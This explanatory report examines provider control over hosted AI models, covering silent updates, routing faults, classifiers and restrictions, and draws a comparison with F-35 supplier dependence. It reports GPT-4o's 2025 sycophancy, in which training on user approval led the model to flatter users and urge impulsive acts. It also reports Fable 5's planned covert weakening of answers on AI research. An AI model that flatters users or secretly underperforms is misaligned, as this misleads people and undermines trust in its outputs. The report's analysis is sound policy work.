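# Provider control over deployed AI models, and whether critical services can rely on them

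## What a provider can change after customers have come to rely on a model

Most organizations that use a large AI model do not have a copy of it. The model runs in a data center, and the customer's software sends it requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format that programs use to call one another. A model used this way is called a hosted model. The provider is the company that developed the model and controls what runs under its name. Sometimes another firm, the host, runs the model and sells access to it. The deployer is the organization that builds a service on the model and is responsible for that service.

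Because the model runs only on the provider's computers, the provider can change it after the deployer has tested it, paid for it and trained staff to use it. The provider can fix a fault for every customer in an afternoon, but it can also introduce a fault, restrict what the model will do, or switch it off. This power can make a service run by a hospital, bank or water company safer in some cases and more vulnerable in others, depending partly on which components process a request, since these include much more than a single model.

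### The path of one request

Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to help doctors interpret laboratory results. When a doctor opens a patient's record, the hospital's software gathers the latest blood tests, the medication list and a scanned letter from another clinic, adds a question and the name of a model, and sends the message.

A router receives each request and decides which machines will handle it. Providers often run one model on several kinds of chip, and faults in this infrastructure can make answers worse even when nothing is wrong with the model itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had three overlapping faults of this kind in August and September 2025, according to InfoQ's (2025) summary of the company's account. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A wrong setting on one group of servers corrupted some output for several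 days. A flaw in a compiler, the software that translates programs into a chip's own instructions, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The symptoms differed between platforms, so the complaints Anthropic received did not point to a single cause.

A safety classifier, a smaller model that looks for dangerous subjects, may then inspect the request and block or redirect it. The hospital's question touches on biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when the company launched its Fable 5 model, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model, Opus 5. On August 7, 2026, it announced a retrained classifier that cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. It expected the change to help with uses such as interpreting lab results and understanding symptoms. A doctor who asked the same question about the same patient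 before and after the change might therefore have received answers from two different models, even though the hospital's software requested Fable 5 both times. Questions that Anthropic considers open to misuse, including some in toxicology, still went to Opus 5.

The model also receives a system prompt, standing instructions that come before the user's question and set things like tone and length. A hospital that calls the API writes its own, but the provider writes the one in a finished product such as a chatbot or programming assistant. A single line in that prompt can affect how well the model performs. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one example. On April 16, 2026, the company told the model inside Claude Code, its programming assistant, to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no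 harm, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line after four days.

Retrieval adds documents to the request, such as the passages of a treatment guideline that a search program ranks as most relevant. Tools let the model act, by searching the web or running a calculation. A deployer can build both, but providers also supply them. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's reference page for one of its models, lists tools including web search, file search and a code interpreter. If a provider changed how its file search ranks passages, the hospital's model could receive a different page of the guideline.

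An encoder turns the scanned letter into numbers that the model can process. On September 25, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company fixed an encoding fault that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two models it had released three days earlier. The models' names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to run their evaluations again. In March, it had fixed a smaller fault of the same kind in GPT-5.4 and told customers in the *Changelog* that they didn't need to do anything.

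A provider can also change the weights, the billions of numbers set by training, which are what most people mean by "the model". The same model's weights can exist in different versions because whoever runs the model can store each number with fewer digits. This is called quantization, and it makes answers cheaper to produce but can make them worse.

A provider can also change how much computing a model uses for each answer. Many current models work through intermediate steps before they reply, and an effort setting controls how long they continue. Anthropic lowered the default in Claude Code from high to medium on March 4, 2026, because long pauses had made the program seem frozen. Users complained that it had become less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on April 7. Finally, a classifier can cut off an answer partway through. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers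 to discard any partial text that arrives before such a refusal.

### Why the name can stay the same

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts these changes into three layers. The model layer consists of the weights, which further training and quantization change. The system layer includes system prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tools, routing and computing budgets. The surface layer is where users interact with the system. There, a chatbot and an API with the same name may behave differently, or one model may replace another mid-conversation. Abraham and Bucknall distinguish the layers because current AI rules apply mainly to the model layer, while many of the changes happen in the system layer.

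The surface layer is easy to overlook. The Claude Code problems of spring 2026 did not affect Anthropic's API, so a company that tested Claude only through the API would have missed what its programmers were complaining about. The model can also change within a conversation. If a deployer has turned on Anthropic's automatic fallback and the classifier blocks a question, another model answers it, and later questions in that conversation can go straight to the substitute for about an hour. Each response includes the name of the model that produced it, so the hospital can track these switches if its software checks for the name.

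None of this need alter the model's name, because the name's job is to direct a request to a service. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, put the point formally. Let *i* be the name, *c* the circumstances of a request (its time, region and account, for example) and *s* the complete configuration that handles it. Serving the request is then a mapping

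*r*(*i*; *c*) = *s*,

and the name is a stable reference only if *r* yields the same *s* in all the circumstances over which somebody wants to rely on it. A hospital that tested a model in March and uses it in May needs stability over those months. A hospital group with sites in two countries needs it across regions as well.

Ristea and Mavroudis analyzed 69,600 responses from six OpenAI model names, gathered between March and May 2026 using the same prompt, settings and account. Each response came with a "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI says identifies the configuration behind the answer. Even the steadiest name, a version of GPT-4o dated May 2024, returned 37 different codes, and a dated version of GPT-4.1 returned 163. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code depends on, and a new code does not prove that the answers differ. The result is good evidence that the system behind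 a fixed name varies, but only weak evidence of how much a doctor would notice.

Providers offer some protection through snapshots, which are versions that they say are fixed. Each snapshot has its own identifier, and choosing a snapshot by its identifier is called pinning. An alias, by contrast, is a name that the provider may redirect to a newer snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the alias "deepseek-chat" in service for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. OpenAI is open about the purpose of its alias "chat-latest", which it redirected on October 7, 2026, and recommends other models for production use.

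A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Under Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias and "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot. Even for a snapshot, Anthropic commits to keeping the weights fixed for the life of the identifier but reserves the right to change the router, the safety classifiers and the software that selects each word.

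A silent update is a change that materially affects a model's behavior and that the provider has not publicly tied to a named version and a date. The biology classifier of August 2026 and OpenAI's image fix in September were not silent, because each company named the models and the date. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI also announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API, keeping the model's name. By contrast, the April 2025 shift that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable was unannounced, according to Ristea and Mavroudis. OpenAI traced it to a training update and rolled it back within four days, but the model was labeled "GPT-4o" throughout, so users could not tell which version they had.

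A provider can fail to announce a change because it does not know about it. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic released an update meant to make Claude Code slightly more efficient. A bug in the update made the program discard its earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and could not have announced the change in behavior before then. An announced change can do just as much damage, but deployers at least know when to test.

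### Changing, restricting and withdrawing

A provider can change a hosted model's behavior, so that the same question gets a better, worse or merely different answer. It can also restrict the model by blocking certain subjects, uses or customers, or withdraw it entirely.

When a provider withdraws a model, the deployer's software usually detects it at once because its requests fail. A changed model keeps answering in the same fluent style, so a deployer that does not test it may learn of the change from a mistake. A restriction can affect new customers but not existing ones. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already been using them, to protect capacity. It did not retire the models or disrupt existing services, so a hospital already using one could continue, but another hospital could not copy the arrangement as a new customer. A provider can also withdraw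 a model from a particular customer, as Anthropic did in July 2025 when it revoked OpenAI's access to Claude under a contract clause about competing products.

Hosts have similar powers. Abraham and Bucknall documented several cases in which the same model differed depending on who ran it. Microsoft's Azure service applies default content filters that OpenAI's own API does not have. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which runs the same weights, does not. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10, which gave Bedrock's customers another 143 days. Buying through a host can therefore reduce the effect of a provider's decision, but the customer then also depends on the host's decisions. This option is becoming more common. OpenAI's models, for instance,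 have been available on Bedrock since June 2026.

Governments rarely operate the machines that run AI models, so they act through the companies that do. They can press a provider to change and restrict a model. After reports in late December 2025 that Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI, could generate sexualized images of minors, the European Commission opened proceedings and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. A government can also force a provider to withdraw a model, as the United States did in June 2026 when it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5. In such a case, the deployer has no contract with the government that made the decision.

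### Models that the provider cannot reach

The alternative is a delivered model, a copy of the weights on computers the provider cannot access. The hospital or its contractor then chooses the system prompt, the classifier, the precision and the date of every update. Abraham and Bucknall's study excluded models available only as downloadable weights because silent updates happen when a provider hosts the model.

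Customers who control a delivered model must also maintain it. If GPT-6 Sol had been a delivered model, its image fault would have remained in each hospital until someone there installed the corrected version, and some hospitals would have been slow to do so. A safety classifier protects a delivered model only if the deployer runs one and keeps it up to date. Even a model with published weights can be hosted. Anyone may download gpt-oss-120b, but a customer who uses it through Together AI is using a hosted model, and Together AI decides how it runs.

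### What makes a service critical

The EU's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities defines critical infrastructure as any asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or part of one, that is necessary for providing an essential service. Essential services are those crucial to vital functions of society, the economy, public health and safety, or the environment. The directive's sectors include energy, banking, health and drinking water.

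A hospital is plainly critical, but under that definition an AI model it uses becomes critical only when it is "necessary", meaning that the hospital can no longer do the work without it. The hospital may come to depend on the model gradually, as staff move to other duties and the older procedure falls out of use.

Chest X-rays in England show how hard it is to judge from outside what a hospital would lose if an AI model were withdrawn. In June 2026, according to the UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, AI tools that act as a second reader for radiologists were available in half of England's NHS trusts, the bodies that run its public hospitals. The government plans to extend them to all trusts by 2029. It cites early data in which radiologists analyzed scans in 4 days on average, compared with 8 days previously for the most complex cases, but the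 two figures aren't directly comparable. A randomized trial in five trusts gives firmer evidence, but only about using AI to move suspicious images up the queue. The UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* reports that this did not significantly shorten the time to a cancer diagnosis. On that evidence, a trust that lost the prioritizing function would probably diagnose cancer no later than it does now, as long as it still had enough radiologists to read the images. A trust that had cut radiologists' posts because it expected the tool to help would be in a much worse position.

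Finance raises a similar difficulty on a larger scale. *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?*, published in Internet Policy Review, cites a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey in which 86% of UK financial firms reported using AI, with fraud detection among the uses. Providers of general-purpose models are also seeking customers in health care. Since October 2026, OpenAI has let eligible organizations accept online the agreement that US health-privacy law requires before a supplier handles patients' records. However, the number of organizations using AI does not show how much they depend on it. A bank whose staff draft letters with a hosted model can manage without it for several days, but a bank that holds payments until a model has checked them for fraud may manage for only minutes.

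## Judging whether a provider's intervention protects or endangers its users

A provider can repair a hosted model because it has access to the machines that run it, but it can also break the model by mistake through that access. A hospital that relies on the model therefore can't get the repairs without some risk of errors, though it can still judge whether a particular provider uses its access well.

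### The arguments for and against keeping control

The main argument for letting a provider keep control is that some faults appear only after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checks each ChatGPT model update with sets of test questions, hands-on trials by in-house experts, safety evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. A bad update got through all of these in April 2025, and OpenAI concluded that its tests would never catch everything. Attackers also keep working after launch. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that it probably couldn't prevent every general method of bypassing the model's safeguards. It aimed to make the remaining methods slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them. To do that, it must be able to change the safeguards after release.

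A provider can repair a hosted model for every customer at once, including a small clinic with no engineers to install the fix, but some repairs reach only some customers. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier ones had. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, the company largely dealt with this by rewording the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chatbot. A counseling service that called the API with its own system prompt would not have received that repair.

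An error can reach just as many users. At the time of the faulty update, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If hospitals ran their own copies of a model, they would update on different days, and those that updated first could warn the rest. Hospitals that share a hosted model may all receive a fault within a day or two, and one that had planned to borrow its neighbor's system in an emergency would find that it had the same fault.

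Deployers also lose the benefit of their own testing, because the system behind a model's name can change. Ristea and Mavroudis call a safety claim "unbound" when nobody can tell whether the name still refers to the tested configuration. If a hospital finds errors in 1% of a model's answers and the provider then changes the model, the hospital no longer knows the model's error rate.

The argument for provider control is strong when a fault is doing harm and deployers cannot fix it themselves, but much weaker when the service is working well and the provider wants a cheaper or more popular model.

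### Questions to ask about an intervention

The argument for provider control assumes that an intervention helps the people it affects, so a deployer should first find out whether it does. The objections are that an intervention can invalidate the deployer's earlier tests without warning, and that a provider's mistake can affect many users at once. It therefore matters whether the deployer can see the change, is told about it, and can reverse it, and how widely it applies. It also matters whether the decision is the provider's own, since governments can act through providers.

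1. Whom does it protect? An intervention may protect the model's users, protect other people from a dangerous user, or protect the provider's business. A single change can do more than one of these.
2. Is it visible? The deployer's software should be able to tell from a response that a limit has affected it. A general warning published on launch day doesn't identify the affected answers.
3. Is there notice? A deployer needs to hear about a change early enough to test it. A provider can reasonably skip this for an urgent repair, as long as it tells customers promptly afterward.
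4. Can anyone reverse it or appeal against it? To reverse a change, the provider must have kept the earlier version in working order. A successful appeal gives one customer an exception and leaves the rule in place for the others.
5. Is its scope limited? The share of all requests is a poor guide on its own, because a tiny share of a provider's traffic may be a large part of one customer's.
6. Who can compel it? If a government or a host can order the change, the provider's own good record is weak evidence of what will happen next.

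### How OpenAI caused and cured GPT-4o's sycophancy

The April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI traced the fault to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, reward signals score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

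Trial users liked the new version, as expected, since its training had rewarded it for being liked. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favorable numbers and launched it, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted. A customer who relied on the Model Spec would therefore have had a false picture of the product, although nobody had intended to mislead them.

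OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, taking about 24 hours to avoid causing new faults. This order was sensible because the quick, partial repair made each further hour of waiting less harmful, giving the engineers time to do the full rollback carefully.

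OpenAI could reverse the update because it still had the earlier model. But it had not announced the update, because it expected users to find the change subtle. Its release notes also contained too little detail. OpenAI promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models even when they seemed minor, to explain their known limitations, and to let behavior problems block a launch even when trial users were happy.

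Rolling back a faulty update does not undo advice that people have already followed. A hospital might buy a model to give second opinions, but a sycophantic one might agree with a doctor who suggested the wrong diagnosis. Ordinary accuracy tests could miss this because they usually use neutral questions. To detect it, the hospital would have to ask about the same case twice, once neutrally and once with a mistaken suggestion from the doctor, and compare the answers. OpenAI said the faulty update was to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so the danger would have been greatest where staff used the chatbot directly.

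### Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic published a 319-page system card with Fable 5. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Anthropic said it would make Fable 5 less effective on requests for help with developing frontier language models, the most capable kind, without telling the user. Examples included building the systems that train such models and designing chips for them. Anthropic named three possible methods: altering the prompt, adding numbers inside the model to steer its answers, and attaching a small set of extra trained weights.

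According to the passage that Willison reproduced, Fable 5 would answer the request itself and not hand it to another model. Some news reports, including *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), instead described the intervention as a silent switch to a weaker model. The difference matters to a deployer because software that checks the name of the model behind each response can detect a switch, but would not have detected this intervention.

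Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The risk was therefore tiny for almost every customer, but not for those few organizations. If they sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for nearly all the affected requests, Anthropic would have weakened 30% or more of their answers. They may well have been heavier users than average, which would make the share lower, but the overall figure of 0.03% does not show how much the policy affected them.

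Criticism began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected objections from people who often disagree about AI safety. Many thought a tool should either do what its user asks or tell the user it won't. Nathan Lambert, who builds openly available models, developed this argument in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to run visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, however frustrating they were, and asked why it hadn't done the same for AI research. In his view, a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is misaligned by definition.

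Other critics suspected the company's motives. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about researchers who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. His objection is harder to assess because users could not check which work the limits covered. Anthropic said that the limits targeted frontier language models and would not affect the vast majority of coding work.

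Anthropic gave reasons both for the restriction and for hiding it. In its system card, it expressed concern about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models. It also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimize their chips. In a statement that Willison quoted, the company said it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust and takes longer to build. It said it could aim an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner, while catching very few harmless requests by mistake.

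Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". It announced that flagged requests would visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that flagged requests on the API would return a reason for the refusal. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers. It kept the restriction itself, which Willison wanted dropped entirely. Lambert credited the company with acting quickly but thought the change did not fully repair the broken trust.

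The reversal was a clear improvement because affected users could now take their work elsewhere, but it did not settle whom the restriction protects. Blocking rival developers might make the world safer, but it would also help Anthropic's business, so an outsider can't infer the motive from the policy. When a provider has a commercial interest in a safeguard, deployers have reason to ask for more evidence that the danger is real. Anthropic's own uncertainty about how severe the danger is makes that request reasonable.

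### The biology classifier that began too broad

Fable 5's limits on biology were far wider than those on AI research, but Anthropic disclosed them. In its launch post, Anthropic described its safeguards as stricter than ideal. It said that the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers were together diverting requests in fewer than 5% of sessions. It promised to tell users about every diversion and to narrow the safeguards as soon as it could.

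Biological requests are hard to judge because the same knowledge can help or harm people. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that judges a request by its subject alone can't separate medicine from weapons research, and people with bad intentions can present their work as ordinary science. Anthropic had also concluded that Fable 5 could give malicious users abilities they couldn't find elsewhere. It chose to block too much at first because the alternative was delaying the whole model by weeks or months.

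To narrow the classifier, Anthropic rewrote the rules defining allowed and restricted content, describing harmless uses in detail. It consulted internal and external experts and retrained the classifier on new examples produced from the rules. It then checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm. As a result, biology diversions fell by 85%, which implies that most of the earlier ones involved questions Anthropic was now willing to let Fable 5 answer.

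A good argument for starting with a broad block is that a provider can lift an excessive one the following month, but nobody can undo the release of a pathogen. The argument is strongest for a new model. Customers had never had Fable 5's help with biology, so they lost nothing they relied on, and the older Opus model still answered them. If Anthropic had imposed the same block on a model that hospitals were already using to interpret test results, it would have taken away a working service. A deployer should therefore judge a restriction on an existing model more severely than one that arrives with a new model.

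Even a welcome change can make test results obsolete. A hospital that tested Fable 5 on biology questions in June was mostly measuring Opus 4.8, the substitute at the time. By August, Opus 5 had become the substitute, so the hospital's results applied to neither Fable 5 nor the model substituting for it.

Researchers who work on subjects that Anthropic still restricts, such as toxicology, can apply for fuller access through its Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The program gives a whole organization or profession a way to appeal, but it would not help a doctor who is unexpectedly blocked while treating a poisoned patient. Safeguards can also widen from one model to the next. For Fable 5.1, which has greater hacking ability than Fable 5, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity, although it expected fewer false positives than Fable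 5 had produced at launch.

### Why a visible limit may have to block more

Anthropic's explanation for hiding its limits on AI research rests on a real trade-off. A visible block tells an honest user what happened, but it also helps a dishonest one learn where the boundary lies. The provider can compensate by blocking a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. If it hides the block, it reveals less about the boundary and can keep that range narrow.

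This reasoning leaves out some drawbacks of secrecy. Once people know that a provider sometimes weakens answers without telling them, anyone who works near the restricted subject has to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate. The people Anthropic most wanted to stop were also probably among those best able to notice the change. An organization with the money and skill to train a frontier model can measure whether the answers it buys are getting worse, while a university group with a small budget may believe the weakened answers.

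In a hypothetical case, a hospital sends 10,000 requests a day to an AI model. If a hidden limit weakens 3 of the answers, staff would have to review all 10,000 to find them. If a visible limit blocks 30 requests, the software can send those 30 to a doctor. The visible limit affects ten times as many requests, but the hospital can manage it much more safely. This is a strong reason for critical services to prefer visible limits, even when they are cruder.

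A provider can also reduce the trade-off by naming the category of a refusal without revealing the exact rule, by giving vetted customers wider access, or by looking for misuse across many requests, which requires keeping records. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for Fable 5's traffic partly for this purpose, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the model as a result. A hospital with strict duties of confidentiality might object too.

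Visible safeguards can be fairly robust. Before launch, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for defeating Fable 5's classifiers, and more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no method that worked universally, though Britain's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a bypass technique prompted the US export controls that led to Fable 5's suspension that June, and that the model returned on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier. No provider can therefore promise that its safeguards won't need urgent changes.

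### Installing an update at once or testing it first

Deployers who can choose when to install an update face a similar problem. Waiting leaves the old fault in place for longer, but updating immediately may break a working service. They can work out which risk is larger with a simple calculation.

Suppose that testing takes *t* days and that each day without the update costs *h*. The update breaks the service with probability *q*, at a cost of *L*, and testing catches a share *c* of such breaks. Installing at once has an expected cost of *q·L*. Testing first costs *h·t* for the delay, plus (1 − *c*)·*q·L* for the breaks that the tests miss. Testing first is therefore better when

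*h·t* + (1 − *c*)·*q·L* < *q·L*,

which simplifies to

*h·t* < *c·q·L*.

The left side is the cost of waiting, and the right side is the expected loss that testing prevents. Suppose testing takes 10 days and catches 80% of breaks, and the update has a 5% chance of causing a $1,000,000 loss. The right side is then 0.8 × 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $40,000, or $4,000 per day of testing. The deployer should test first if the old fault costs less than $4,000 a day, and install the update immediately if it costs more.

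An option between these two is often better. Suppose a two-day test would catch 60% of breaks. The table gives the expected cost of each choice for three values of *h*.

| Daily cost of the old fault | Install at once | Test for 2 days | Test for 10 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $500 | $50,000 | $21,000 | $15,000 |
| $4,000 | $50,000 | $28,000 | $50,000 |
| $20,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 | $210,000 |

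At $4,000 a day, a full test is no better than no test, but a short test costs little more than half as much as either. Another day of testing is worthwhile if it raises the share of breaks caught by more than *h*/(*q·L*), which is 8 percentage points at $4,000 a day. The first days of testing usually find the most obvious breaks, so a deployer with an urgent update should consider a short test before skipping testing.

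The formula treats the daily cost as constant, but that cost may jump when a security flaw becomes public and attackers begin to use it. The formula also leaves out the cost of waiting for a corrected update after testing catches a break. If the correction took another 20 days, the threshold in the example would fall from $4,000 to about $3,700 a day.

The probabilities are guesses, and *c* is especially doubtful. A longer test raises *c* only if it measures the right thing. OpenAI's launch checks did not measure sycophancy, so running them for longer might have added little. The loss *L* also depends on how quickly the deployer can go back to the old version. If that takes only minutes, most breaks cause little loss and there is less need to test beforehand. This doesn't hold for irreversible harm, such as a patient's death, and an average in dollars is a poor way to decide how much of that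 risk to accept.

The formula also doesn't show who bears the losses. A provider deciding when to update a hosted model may count only its own support bills and damaged reputation. Its estimate of *L* may then be far too low for the hospital, which bears most of the loss if the update fails. Adding up each deployer's separate losses can also understate the total, because hospitals that could normally help one another may all fail together. If every deployer waits for others to try an update first, nobody discovers its faults. A provider can avoid this by releasing the update to a few willing customers before the rest.

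The calculation's most important assumption is that the deployer can choose when to install an update. When a provider changes a hosted model without notice, every customer gets the update at once, even if testing it first would have a lower expected cost. With the same figures and an old fault that costs $1,000 a day, testing for 10 days reduces the expected cost from $50,000 to $20,000, so being able to delay the update is worth $30,000 to the deployer each time.

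## What arms exports show about control kept by a supplier

A hospital that ran its own copy of a model could decide when to install an update, but it would still rely on the developer to write one. Air forces that buy foreign fighter jets have been in a similar position for decades. They own the aircraft and keep them on their own airfields, but many of the parts, repairs and data come from the seller's country. In 2025, this dependence caused a public controversy over the F-35, a stealth fighter that the American company Lockheed Martin builds. According to The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025), 16 armed forces together had more than 1,100 F-35s in service at the time.

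### The claim of a kill switch

In early March 2025, the United States abruptly stopped sending military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. In response, news outlets in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and Britain discussed within about a week whether the F-35 fighter jet had a kill switch, a way for a supplier to disable a delivered product remotely and at once. The rumor predated the crisis but now spread quickly. Some people claimed online that the jet's eight million lines of code hid a back door, and many urged Canada to cancel its order.

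Belgium's chief of defense, General Frederik Vansina, said on March 5 that he had no indication that such a thing was possible. Two days later, the Swiss defense department said that nobody could block the jets by interfering with their electronics, and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use them in its own defense. Lockheed Martin referred journalists to these two statements in an email. On March 18, the F-35 Joint Program Office, the Pentagon body that manages the program, said, "There is no kill switch."

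In *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, Trevithick and Rogoway (2025) found no evidence of a back door in any F-35 in service. However, a buyer can hardly prove that eight million lines of code contain none, and Lockheed Martin and the F-35 program office both had an interest in calming customers. Trevithick and Rogoway argued that the United States wouldn't need a back door, because it could get the same result a little later by ending its support. When they asked the program office about its procedures for disconnecting a country, a spokesperson replied that the program remained committed to giving every user full support.

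### What an F-35 needs from the United States

Before a flight, crews load mission data files into the jet. These describe the radars and missiles it may meet. The jet's software uses them to identify what its sensors detect while emitting as few signals as possible, and to plot the route on which an enemy is least likely to notice it. In a war, the files need frequent updates. A 90-person laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida provides them for Australia, Canada and Britain. Italy's air force has produced its own file, so foreign staff can do some of this work. But US policy forbids the partner countries to run independent tests outside the continental United States.

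A country that lost this service would keep its last file, which would still work against the threats it described. The file would become less useful as an enemy moved its missiles or introduced new radars, which might take years in peacetime but only weeks in a war.

The Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) monitors each F-35's condition and manages its maintenance and parts. Crews also use it to load mission data and to download what the jet's sensors recorded. The Pentagon is gradually replacing it with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). The Aviationist stresses that neither network connects to the flight controls, so a country that lost access could still fly its jets, though maintenance would become far more complicated. Trevithick and Rogoway are more concerned that pilots without up-to-date planning data would be easier to detect and shoot down. Several countries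 have worked on firewalls to limit the data they share through ALIS, but a firewall doesn't replace the parts and data that come from the United States.

Spare parts for the F-35 are scarce even when nobody is withholding them, and shortages are among the most common explanations for the low share of American F-35s that are ready to fly. A country cut off from new deliveries could use its own stock and then take parts from grounded jets. It would struggle to buy or smuggle substitutes because even the smallest components must be extremely precise.

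Buyers also depend on others for repairs. Lockheed Martin and, to a lesser extent, the engine maker Pratt & Whitney kept key data rights, which give them substantial control over maintenance. Many of the jet's electronic units are sealed for export-control reasons, and operators must send them to designated facilities because their own engineers don't have the knowledge to fix them. The stealth coating also needs special equipment.

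A fleet that lost its supplier's support would decline, but how fast is much less certain. Trevithick and Rogoway expect the jets to start becoming unusable quickly. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, writes in RUSI's *US Weapons and European Capability Gaps* that there is no kill switch, but that losing parts, updates or maintenance could rapidly degrade a fleet and eventually make it non-viable. He does not estimate how many months this would take.

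### What the buyers did

The first minister to express doubts about the F-35 was Nuno Melo, the defense minister of Portugal, which had not ordered it. On March 13, 2025, he said the United States might limit the aircraft's use, maintenance or components. Portugal still hasn't chosen a replacement for its F-16s. *Caças suecos aceleram na corrida para substituir F-16* (Cabrita-Mendes, 2026) reported four candidates in November 2026. *U.S. Makes F-35 Push As Portugal Weighs F-16 Replacement* (Newdick, 2026) reported in October that the United States is promoting the F-35 against European rivals. Portugal will invite bids to replace 24 aircraft only after it adopts its next military spending law, according to *Dassault Confirms a Formal Rafale Offer to Portugal Submitted in July* (Großwald, 2026).

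Canada had signed a contract for 88 F-35 jets when Mark Carney became prime minister in 2025. He ordered a review of the purchase in response to President Trump's threats over trade and annexation. Trump also mused that year about selling allies jets with limited capabilities. The review was still open when the air force received its first two jets in October 2026, though it should have ended a year earlier, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada receives its first F-35 jets from U.S* (2026). Canada has committed money for at least 16 jets and ordered spare parts, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase after RCAF received its first jets* (2026). It may combine them with Gripen E fighters from the Swedish company Saab, which could build them in Canada. A mixed fleet would make Canada less dependent on the United States but would not end that dependence, because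 the Gripen E has an American engine.

Switzerland is buying fewer F-35 fighter jets because of their cost. It agreed to buy 36 for about 6 billion Swiss francs and now expects about 30, the first of which should arrive in 2028. Keeping all 36 would cost another 1.1 billion francs. A parliamentary committee found that the fixed price Switzerland thought it had agreed never existed, according to Larson (2026) in *Switzerland Is Cutting Back on Its Lockheed Martin F-35A Joint Strike Fighter*. The government ruled out cancelling the purchase because of the worsening security situation, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss set to buy six fewer F-35 fighter jets*. In September 2026, parliament's larger chamber also declined to stop the purchase, as Kleinschmidt (2026) reported in *Nationalrat will F-35-Beschaffung trotz Problemen nicht stoppen*. The Swiss procurement agency, armasuisse, warns that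 without the contract the country could not guarantee the security of its airspace from 2032, when its current fighters reach the end of their service life.

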